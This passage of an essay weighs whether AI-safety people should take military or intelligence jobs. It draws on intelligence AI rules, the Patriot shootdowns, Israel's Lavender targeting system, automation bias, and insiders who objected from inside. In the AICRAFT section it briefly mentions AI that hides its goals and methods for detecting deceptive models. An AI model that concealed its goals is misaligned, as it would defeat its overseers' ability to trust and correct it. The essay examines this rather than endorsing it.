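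Matheny's career is good evidence that someone worried about extinction can reach a senior intelligence post and fund research that nobody else is funding at that scale. But his influence came mostly from controlling research money, which an analyst or software engineer wouldn't do. The intelligence agencies adopted their AI rules after he left, so none of those rules can be traced to him.

### What the rules said

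ODNI published six AI ethics principles in July 2020, covering matters such as respect for the law, transparency and human-centred development. MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles Framework for IC* quotes the accompanying guide as saying that the principles don't change any existing law or policy. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits agencies to transparency only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability", so they can keep almost anything secret without breaking that commitment.

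In 2024, a group was drafting more detailed rules. Beieler told The Washington Times that the group had grown out of a meeting of machine-learning specialists inside the agencies more than five years earlier. He wanted good practices that would last no matter who won the election. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the rules on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office.

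ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, keep testing its models, audit them periodically and record them in a central registry. Staff must have a way to report misuse, anonymously where appropriate, and must be able to reject an AI system's recommendations. Agencies should normally tell readers when AI has substantially influenced a piece of intelligence.

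This is probably the best public example of technical insiders getting safeguards into intelligence rules. Its weakness is that agencies run their own audits and can grant themselves waivers from the minimum safety practices, as long as they report each one to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. That officer passes the waivers to ODNI's privacy official. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish the number of waivers.

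The strictest rules came from the White House. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had a companion framework that banned nine uses of AI in national security. Besides protecting human control over nuclear decisions, it barred agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone
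- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without a clear warning

Other bans covered unlawful discrimination, unlawful suppression of speech, most emotion recognition, and final decisions on immigration status.

### Which rules still apply

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
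| Federal law on intelligence AI | In force; Congress strengthened it in December 2025 |
| 2020 ethics principles | Almost certainly in force |
| ICD 505 | Probably in force, but it relies on documents Trump cancelled |
| October 2024 framework | Cancelled on 5 June 2026 |
| Its replacement | Due by 3 September 2026; no public sign of it |

The law is the most secure of these. It requires the director's AI policies to be consistent with the ethics principles "or any successor guidance" (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*), so a director can rewrite the principles but can't easily ignore them. The 2025 changes, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, require testing standards that match a model's risks, including its safety and lawfulness. Someone inside has to write those standards, and how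 carefully they do it could make the standards much better or worse.

It is harder to judge how much of ICD 505 still applies. The Trump administration amended it to remove references to diversity policies, which suggests that officials read it and chose to keep the rest, at least at first. But ICD 505 directs agencies to base their risk rules on the October 2024 framework. Agencies may still have to follow the nine bans if the chief AI officer had already copied them into a separate intelligence document. Otherwise, most of the bans probably no longer apply. Some of the banned conduct is illegal anyway, and ICD 505 has its own rule on disclosing AI use to readers, so the biggest potential losses are the limits on emotion recognition and casualty estimates.

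A rule listed on a government website may no longer be in force. In July 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* page still listed the October 2024 framework, a month after Trump had cancelled it.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, criticizes Trump's memorandum for telling agencies to respect civil liberties without explaining how. The replacement policy might explain this, and the memorandum calls for it to be as consistent as possible with the AI rules for civilian agencies. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which could loosen or tighten the limits without the public knowing.

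### What outsiders can find out

Public documents and published research cannot show whether an agency carried out its audits, or whether a president changed course after an analyst's warning. The documents can establish who signed a rule, what it required and when someone cancelled it, and the research can show that a method works, as it did for forecasting.

Declassified files sometimes show outsiders what analysts argued. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau turned out to be right, but its dissent didn't prevent the war. Outsiders know this because the government published the dissent the following year, after the invasion. If a similar dissent has ever stopped a war, the memo may still be secret because nobody has thought to request it.

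Counting the known cases can be misleading because insiders' successes and abuses may become public at different rates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of successes and 40% of abuses eventually become public. Five known successes and 20 known abuses would then mean about 50 of each. If the percentages were reversed, the same public record would mean about 13 successes and 200 abuses. Nobody outside the agencies knows the real percentages, so there is little evidence for confident claims that insiders there usually succeed or usually fail.

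The evidence on surveillance is slightly better in Britain, where the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the intelligence agencies and publishes a yearly report that includes their errors in using surveillance powers. The report can show that an agency broke a rule, but not whether one worried employee prevented another breach.

Secrecy affects which intelligence jobs make sense for someone from AI safety. IARPA publishes much of its research, so outside experts can tell a programme manager that a project is useless or dangerous. An analyst in a secret unit can get that criticism only from cleared colleagues. Anyone considering such a job would benefit from finding out before accepting whether someone in the unit has recently changed a conclusion because a junior person objected.

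## Whether more reliable military AI does less harm

If insiders mostly influence how well military AI works, the value of joining depends largely on whether a system that works better hurts fewer people.

Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, safety staff and commanders want the same thing, because a missile that hits a bus by mistake is both a tragedy and a waste of a weapon. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, arguing that AI weapons which fail in unfamiliar places, or which nobody properly oversees, also make an army less effective.

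The opposing view is that commanders hold back partly because they don't trust the technology, and that once engineers make it more reliable, commanders use it more often and check it less. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". He says that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who weren't the intended targets, because precision became an argument for using more force.

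But inaccurate weapons don't always make commanders cautious. In 1941 a British study found that only about a third of the bombers recorded as attacking their targets had got within five miles of them. The Royal Air Force responded by attacking whole cities, which were easier to hit.

### When fewer errors mean more deaths

A short formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

*wrongful harm* = *number of uses* × *error rate* × *harm per error*

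To take made-up numbers, suppose an army uses a targeting system 1,000 times a year, the system picks the wrong target 10% of the time, and each mistake kills two civilians. If engineers halve the error rate, civilian deaths fall from 200 a year to 100 as long as commanders use the system no more than before, but stay at 200 if they use it twice as often.

| | Uses a year | Error rate | Deaths from errors |
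| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the improvement | 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Use stays the same | 1,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Use grows by half | 1,500 | 5% | 150 |
| Use doubles | 2,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Use triples | 3,000 | 5% | 300 |

Halving the error rate saves lives only if use less than doubles. Cutting it to a tenth saves lives unless use grows at least tenfold, so a large improvement is much more likely to save lives than a small one. This assumes that the harm per error stays the same. If commanders trust the better system with bigger bombs and each error kills four people instead of two, halving the error rate saves no lives even if use stays the same.

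The effect of wider use also depends on what it replaces. Suppose that before the improvement the army was also planning 2,000 attacks a year without AI, and getting 15% of them wrong. At two deaths per mistake, those attacks add 600 deaths to the original 200. If the improved system takes over all 3,000 attacks, deaths from errors fall from 800 to 300, even though use of the system has tripled. So people can reasonably welcome wider use only if they expect AI to replace worse methods rather than make extra attacks possible.

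The formula leaves out the harm a system does when it works as intended. If software correctly finds a militant at home with his children, a commander may still attack and kill the children, and better accuracy would not prevent that.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically at anything its software classifies as a threat. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after mistaking them for enemy missiles. The airmen Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White were killed. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it.

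The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Two of the 11 planes and missiles they brought down were therefore friendly planes. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. If each sortie was equally likely to be shot down by a Patriot, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 95% chance of showing no mistakes.

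But testers could have found the causes before a shootdown. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were very broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also investigated. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

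The Army's head of air defence artillery had similar worries about the crews and asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces these and other military accidents further back, to how the armed forces buy and develop software. A careful tester or programme manager could have worked on that problem years before the war.

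This case fits the view that safety staff and commanders want the same thing. Nobody in the Army wanted to shoot down allied pilots, and better testing and training would probably have saved them. A better Patriot was also unlikely to lead to many more attacks, because the number of incoming missiles depends mostly on the enemy.

But wanting the same thing wasn't enough to get the problem fixed. Commanders can want a safe system and still spend the money on something else. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying the problem was "not exactly a surprise", and that the board was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

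Limiting Patriot's use might have worked sooner than new software. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, pointed out that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there was friendly. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot couldn't tell a plane from a missile, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

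### Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham didn't name, told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the habits of known members, such as whom they phoned, and looked for the same habits in other people. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

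About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it was right about 90% of them. The army then approved using it widely. One officer said that staff checked for mistakes at first but later only confirmed that the target was a man, and that he spent about 20 seconds on each. The army usually struck these men at home at night, with their families present. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

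The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject this account. They call Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people they may attack. They say an analyst must examine each target independently, another officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. They also say these tools make errors less likely. In a statement the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF denied using any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

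That last denial is hard to believe, since Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The rest is harder to judge, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. The rules may have required an independent examination that many officers skipped.

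Other reports raise doubts about how carefully the Israeli military used its AI tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points more to speed than accuracy. The Jerusalem Post relayed a Washington Post report that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether AI recommendations got enough scrutiny. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. None of these sources confirms the 20-second checks or the limits on civilian deaths.

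If the officers' account is accurate, a fairly good test result led the army to use Lavender more and check it less. The 90% figure applied only to the sample that officers had checked, and it went out of date. One officer said that on days without enough targets they lowered the threshold score for attacking someone, and the system started marking police and civil defence workers. A tester with some authority could have insisted on a new sample every time the threshold changed.

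Even perfect accuracy would have saved few civilians under the reported policy. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such homes, everyone inside dies, and Lavender has identified 90 of the men correctly. The 90 correct strikes kill 900 civilians and the ten mistaken ones kill 110, counting the wrongly marked men, for a total of 1,010. If Lavender made no mistakes, 1,000 civilians would die if the army still bombed 100 homes, and 900 if it bombed only the 90 correctly identified ones.

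*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about their analysis of Lavender, makes much the same point in its title. The limit on civilian deaths mattered far more in this example than the error rate.

It's less clear how much of the bombing the software caused. Ben Daniel recounts a report that, about two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When he was told that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel concludes that leaders already wanted mass killing and that AI supplied the means. But leaders who didn't care about targets might have bombed just as heavily without AI, as the Royal Air Force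 did. So Lavender is better evidence that accuracy doesn't prevent harm than that accuracy causes it.

### Whether human checks catch the errors

Most militaries answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check what the system recommends. But reviewers can become less careful as the software improves. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 3%. If engineers halve the software's error rate to 5%, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of mistakes, the final error rate rises to 4%. The army then makes more mistakes with the better software, even if it doesn't use it more often.

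Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain why reviewers may relax at the wrong time. A model can do well in testing and then get much worse in conditions its training didn't cover, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An operator who has watched the model succeed for months has little reason to expect this and may see no sign of it on the screen.

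One position paper argues for stricter oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and helps decide on the use of lethal force, even if a person approves each attack. That would cover Lavender, whereas Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover software of this kind. But the paper doesn't measure how often the people approving attacks miss mistakes.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn published a study in 2024 in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. However,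 the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, and soldiers might behave differently.

A tester could measure the problem directly by putting known mistakes on an operator's screen during training and counting how many the operator catches. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. This would measure how well the operator and the software work together, which matters more than the software's accuracy alone.

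### AICRAFT and the pace of adoption

The disagreement about reliability came up in early 2026, when AE Studio, a technology company, posted on an online forum inviting alignment researchers to join a programme called AICRAFT. These researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and many of them write on the forum. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the programme.

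AE Studio offered to choose six researchers and lend each an engineering team for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000, and the engineers would spend more than 60 hours. AE Studio would then recommend the most promising projects to DARPA for another three months of work. It described this as the first direct contact between DARPA and the alignment research community, and hoped it would lead to much larger government funding.

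Its main argument was that the military can't field an AI system that hides its goals or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to pay for alignment research.

One commenter strongly opposed to war objected that militaries are about the worst possible users of AI because they want it to be dangerous. They compared the advert to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference, and said that AI that faithfully obeys an army isn't safe for anyone else. They wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including a commitment to peace.

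The programme's defenders replied that AICRAFT funded basic science, not weapons. They added that the Pentagon would build AI whether or not alignment researchers took part, so a boycott would only make its systems less safe. They dismissed the call for peaceful AI, saying that nobody knew how to turn it into a technical method.

The second reply doesn't fit well with AE Studio's pitch. If the Pentagon can't field AI that behaves unpredictably, alignment research removes an obstacle to fielding it, and a boycott might slow deployment. If the Pentagon would field the AI anyway, a boycott would make it more dangerous, but then the military's need for reliability is weaker than AE Studio suggested. The Patriot case fits this second possibility, since the Army went to war with a problem that didn't surprise the Defense Science Board.

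The defenders are right that basic research is far from a weapon, and a method for detecting a deceptive model could be just as useful to civilian companies, depending partly on whether researchers can publish it. Another commenter asked who would own the code and whether anyone could release the results. These seem better questions for an applicant than whether DARPA's money is tainted.

There is little direct evidence of how much safety work speeds up adoption. The Pentagon's responsible AI staff say that speeding it up is part of their job, but this doesn't show that they succeed. According to Abraham's sources, a single accuracy check led to much wider use of Lavender. If Lavender had failed the check, its wider use might have been delayed, or officers under pressure to find targets might have used the system anyway. No published study seems to have compared similar military projects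 with and without safety staff to see which entered service sooner.

### Jobs that help on either view

Improving reliability is more likely to reduce harm where commanders can't respond by using the system much more. Nuclear early warning is probably the clearest example. If a warning system checks for missiles once a minute and one check in a million gives a false alarm, it would produce a false alarm about every two years. Halving the error rate would reduce that to one about every four years, and nobody could use the system more often, because it already runs day and night.

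Commanders could still come to trust the system too much, and an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might not question a false alarm. The most useful nuclear jobs would therefore probably include maintaining a second, independent source of warning, showing the officer on duty how uncertain the system's warnings are, and keeping AI out of the decision to launch. People on both sides of the argument about reliability should welcome that work, but few such jobs exist.

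Defences against incoming missiles are similar, because the enemy largely determines how often the defences fire. Software that finds new targets for an attacking force is the hardest case to judge. Improving it may save lives if the force would have made the same attacks anyway, but may lead to more deaths if it wouldn't have.

Legal review can reduce the harm that AI does when the AI works as intended. A lawyer can object to a strike on a correctly identified militant because too many civilians would die. One of Abraham's sources said that when the army cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike from 15 to five, attacks became really difficult, because officers couldn't bomb a house while the whole family was at home. In the example of the militant at home with ten civilians, a limit of five would have ruled out all 100 strikes.

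The army later raised the limit again. Another officer said its international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths. If he is right, the army's lawyers allowed the policy, so a legal job reduces harm only if the person in it is willing to say no and commanders have to listen.

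## What happens to people who object from inside

When a lawyer tells a commander that a strike would be illegal, the commander may accept the advice, ignore it, ask a different lawyer or have the first one transferred. People who expect to be ignored or transferred have a reason to keep quiet, so an institution can silence objectors without punishing many of them.

### Leaving, speaking up and staying effective

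The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in an organisation that is going wrong can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to speak.

When quitting is easy, objections from inside can weaken, because the people who care most tend to leave first. If the three most careful testers in an office resign over a bad drone, the remaining staff are less likely to object to the next one. But a manager has little reason to listen to someone who will clearly stay whatever happens.

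Hirschman noticed that people who stay in an organisation to limit harm can become more convinced that it needs them as it becomes more dangerous to the public. An official could therefore feel most obliged to stay when staying achieves least. War on the Rocks' *Let's Give Mattis a Break* applied Hirschman's scheme to appointees who may have joined the first Trump administration to temper its more extreme policies.

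Some scholars have concluded from Hirschman's work that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa disagrees in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that people who can't easily leave have more reason to act together and demand changes. But US law bars soldiers from unionising or striking, and those who jointly refuse orders risk a charge of mutiny.

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, watched officials who doubted the Vietnam War keep their jobs but lose influence. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Colleagues encouraged George Ball, the under secretary of state, to be the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. Ball felt he had done his duty and his colleagues felt they had given him a fair hearing, but the war still escalated.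 Hirschman later drew on this account and added that colleagues can discount the official doubter's objections in advance once they know what he will say.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, which makes insiders unwilling to use their influence, whereas domestication takes it away. Officials in this trap stay silent on one decision so that people will listen to them on the next. They avoid resigning for similar reasons, because they think they couldn't prevent anything after they left.

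Saving influence for later can make sense. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an official will face five bad decisions. The first objection has a 20% chance of working, and each objection halves the chance for the next. If the decisions matter equally, objecting every time reverses about 0.39 decisions on average, while objecting only to the last reverses 0.2. But if the last decision matters ten times as much as each of the others, objecting only to it does as much good on average as reversing 2 ordinary decisions, compared with 0.5 for objecting every time.

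Waiting therefore makes sense if a much bigger decision is coming and the official recognises it and then speaks up. Thomson's account suggests that many never speak up, because there is always another decision to wait for.

The White House also gave doubters much of the work of calming the war's critics, because they were good at talking to people who shared their doubts. One colleague who had worked on Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to put a question mark after the title. People who refuse military jobs worry that conscientious insiders will make military AI look respectable, and this is a documented case of something very similar.

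Thomson was a witness with strong views, and he admits the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet. According to The American Conservative, Ball spent several months in 1964 and 1965 holding back a blunt memo that called the war unwinnable. When asked much later why he hadn't resigned in protest, Ball said President Johnson would have used leaks to discredit him.

In "Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars" (Los Angeles Times, 1993), Thomson described what happened to other officials who doubted the Vietnam War. The State Department moved Paul Kattenburg, its most experienced Vietnam expert, to a consular post in Guyana. Thomson himself left quietly in 1966 and did not criticise the war in print until nine months later. Four Foreign Service officers later resigned over Bosnia in about a year, and all denounced the policy publicly. Thomson thought they risked less,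 because critics of the Vietnam War could expect to be accused of being soft on communism. The risk of objecting depends partly on the country's politics at the time.

### Objecting to the atomic bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, signed a report against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of observers from many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely, and that other nations might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

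Franck had reportedly agreed to work on the project only if he could later put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. He took the report to Washington on 12 June but didn't get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. On 1 June, unknown to the Chicago group, Stimson's advisory committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. Four leading project scientists then advised that no demonstration of the bomb was likely to end the war.

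The Franck Report did not affect the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The members of Franck's group kept their careers, and one of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published the report in 1946. The group understood the weapon and correctly predicted one of its main consequences, but they had no place on the committee that made the decision, and they wrote to it too late.

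Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that in March 1944 the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to go home to Britain.

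Security officers produced a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the atomic bomb's secrets. He showed that some of the conversations in it were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. Because his colleagues didn't know he was leaving in protest, his departure couldn't influence them.

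Few others had similar doubts about continuing, according to CERN Courier. Rotblat found that those who did have doubts wanted to see whether the physics worked, hoped the bomb would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat may also have simplified his story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the project partly pushed him out. Groves distrusted foreign scientists who might take secrets home, and the head of the British team had reasons to remove people who weren't British citizens. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves, which makes the news about Germany a likelier reason for his leaving than the dinner.

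As far as anyone knows, Rotblat's resignation didn't delay the bomb. His influence came from later work outside government. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Alberto Mora's unsigned memo

The best case for staying and objecting concerns interrogation. In December 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh methods for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, including hooding, forced nudity, stress positions and the use of dogs to frighten them. Alberto Mora, a political appointee who was the Navy's general counsel, found out when the head of the Navy's criminal investigators, whose staff had raised the alarm, came to him.

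Mora took his concerns twice to William Haynes, the Pentagon's top lawyer, and the methods stayed in force. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes an unsigned memo saying that some of the methods could amount to torture. He said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld had suspended the methods. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

This worked partly because Mora had legal expertise and his superiors didn't want a signed document that might later appear in court. He also avoided Ball's mistake of letting people treat his objection as a routine part of the discussion.

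But Mora's victory was incomplete. Rumsfeld set up a working group on interrogation, and the Justice Department gave it a legal opinion permitting much of what Mora opposed. The group's leaders finished its report in April 2003 without showing him the final version, and he learned about it only after the Abu Ghraib scandal broke the next year. Thomson had seen senior officials exclude experts in the same way in the 1960s as an issue became more sensitive. Mora probably did prevent some abuse at Guantánamo, though, because the methods Rumsfeld approved in April 2003 left out hooding, nudity and dogs.

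He kept his job until 2006, when he moved to a senior legal post at Walmart. The public learned what he had done from a *New Yorker* article that February.

### The reservists of Unit 8200

In 2014, 43 Unit 8200 reservists wrote to Israel's prime minister and the heads of the army and military intelligence, refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information about people with no connection to violence, and that Israel used it to pressure them into becoming informers. Some described looking for details such as illnesses, money problems or sexual orientation.

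Government and opposition leaders condemned the letter, and about 200 other members of the unit signed a reply rejecting it. The army later dismissed the letter's 43 signers from reserve duty. There is no public sign that the letter changed how the unit worked.

A later disclosure had a more visible effect. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources included people in Israeli military intelligence who spoke anonymously. The next month Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services, although the unit could move its data to another supplier.

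These cases are all famous, so they are a biased sample. Franck had a Nobel Prize, and Mora had direct access to the Pentagon's top lawyer. Rotblat's story took 40 years to become public. Quieter objections mostly go unrecorded, whether they worked or not, so these cases show how objections can work or fail but not how often they do.

### What the law allows

The options for objecting vary widely by job. The table outlines the American rules, and anyone thinking of using them should talk to a lawyer first.

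| Job | Leaving | Refusing a task | Who may hear about secret wrongdoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldier or officer | Not at will; officers need the service to accept their resignation | Only if the order is unlawful | The chain of command, an inspector general, members of Congress |
| Pentagon civil servant | Can resign | The law protects refusal to break a law, rule or regulation | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, sometimes Congress |
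| Intelligence employee | Can resign | Much less legal protection | Mainly supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees |
| Political appointee | Can resign | Almost no protection from dismissal | Much the same recipients as colleagues in the same agency |

Military courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys risks being wrong. An order to use targeting software with a worrying error rate usually isn't obviously illegal the way an order to shoot prisoners is. Conscientious objector status doesn't help much, because it requires opposition to all war. Ehren Watada, an Army lieutenant who refused to go to Iraq in 2006 but offered to serve in Afghanistan, faced a court-martial that ended in a mistrial, and the Army discharged him in 2009.

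Whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger, but usually not those who just disagree with a policy. Suppose a programme manager skips the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous weapon. A civilian tester who reports this to an inspector general probably has legal protection. A tester who objects that the weapon leaves its operator too little judgment has a much weaker claim to protection, because the directive never defines how much is appropriate.

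Even clear protections can fail in practice. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the Pentagon inspector general took an average of 526 days to investigate reprisals against service members, nearly three times the 180-day limit. An agency can also suspend a security clearance, which for many people means losing the job. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, the board that hears civil servants' appeals can't review the agency's reasons. Intelligence staff have to rely largely on internal reviews and normally can't take a reprisal claim to court.

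Someone who gives classified information to the press risks prison, whatever their motives. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist secret documents on drone strikes. They showed that during one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed weren't the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. What Hale revealed matters to anyone worried about mistaken targeting, but defendants charged under the Espionage Act can't argue that a disclosure served the public.

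These restrictions last after the job ends. People who have had access to the most sensitive material must submit books and articles on related subjects for government review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book, even though the government didn't claim in that case that it contained secrets. A tester who resigns and wants to write about autonomous weapons may need the Pentagon's permission first.

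Britain's main whistleblower protections don't cover the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Current and former intelligence staff commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without authority, and they have no public-interest defence.

### Objectors since 2025

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he would replace the Navy's. He said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". None of them is publicly known to have blocked an order from him, so the dismissals look more like a warning than a punishment for dissent. They give lower-ranking lawyers a reason to be careful about saying no.

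In September 2025, the US military began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command had warned beforehand that the strikes could be illegal, but higher officials overruled him. Careful people who take such jobs hope to give this kind of advice, but his doesn't seem to have prevented anything.

Intelligence officials have also lost posts after producing unwelcome findings. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after it contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Her office said she was removing political bias. In August Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had cast doubt in an early assessment on President Trump's claim that American strikes had destroyed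 Iran's nuclear programme. The Pentagon gave little explanation, so a link between the assessment and his dismissal is plausible but unproven.

The offices that protect objectors have become weaker. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 and the head of the Office of Special Counsel the next month. The appeals board for civil servants then spent about six months without enough members to decide cases. That September Hegseth promised to end anonymous complaints in the Pentagon's inspector general system. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management finalised a rule that makes it easier to fire people in an estimated 50,000 policy-influencing posts. Those posts could easily include jobs drafting rules on autonomous weapons.

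Technology staff have mostly left for reasons other than the use of AI in war. Nearly everyone at the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists in the Pentagon, resigned in the spring of 2025. They told Politico that Elon Musk's government-efficiency team had pushed them aside. The dispute was about who ran the Pentagon's technology.

No named Pentagon employee appears to have publicly objected to a particular military use of AI, although several people have resigned from AI companies over military contracts. Pentagon staff may agree with how the military uses AI, or they may object through channels the public can't see. They may also be afraid to speak publicly, since the government put one federal technologist on leave for writing about something as mild as hiring rules.

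### How service changes people

An insider can also stop objecting because they no longer see anything wrong. In *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*, the Army lawyer describes how this can start with small habits. At first saluting felt so unnatural that she hummed a patriotic tune to convince herself it was proper. Years later she remembered calling her old political theory professor, a Gandhi scholar, "sir", which she had never done before.

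She says she kept her original values while absorbing the Army's, and there is no reason to think she is being dishonest. But if service had changed her memory without her noticing, it could also have changed her judgement of which values she had kept. A National Guard veteran told her he hadn't absorbed a foreign ethic this way. She replied that she wouldn't expect that in the Guard or the reserves, because absorbing the ethic took years of full-time service.

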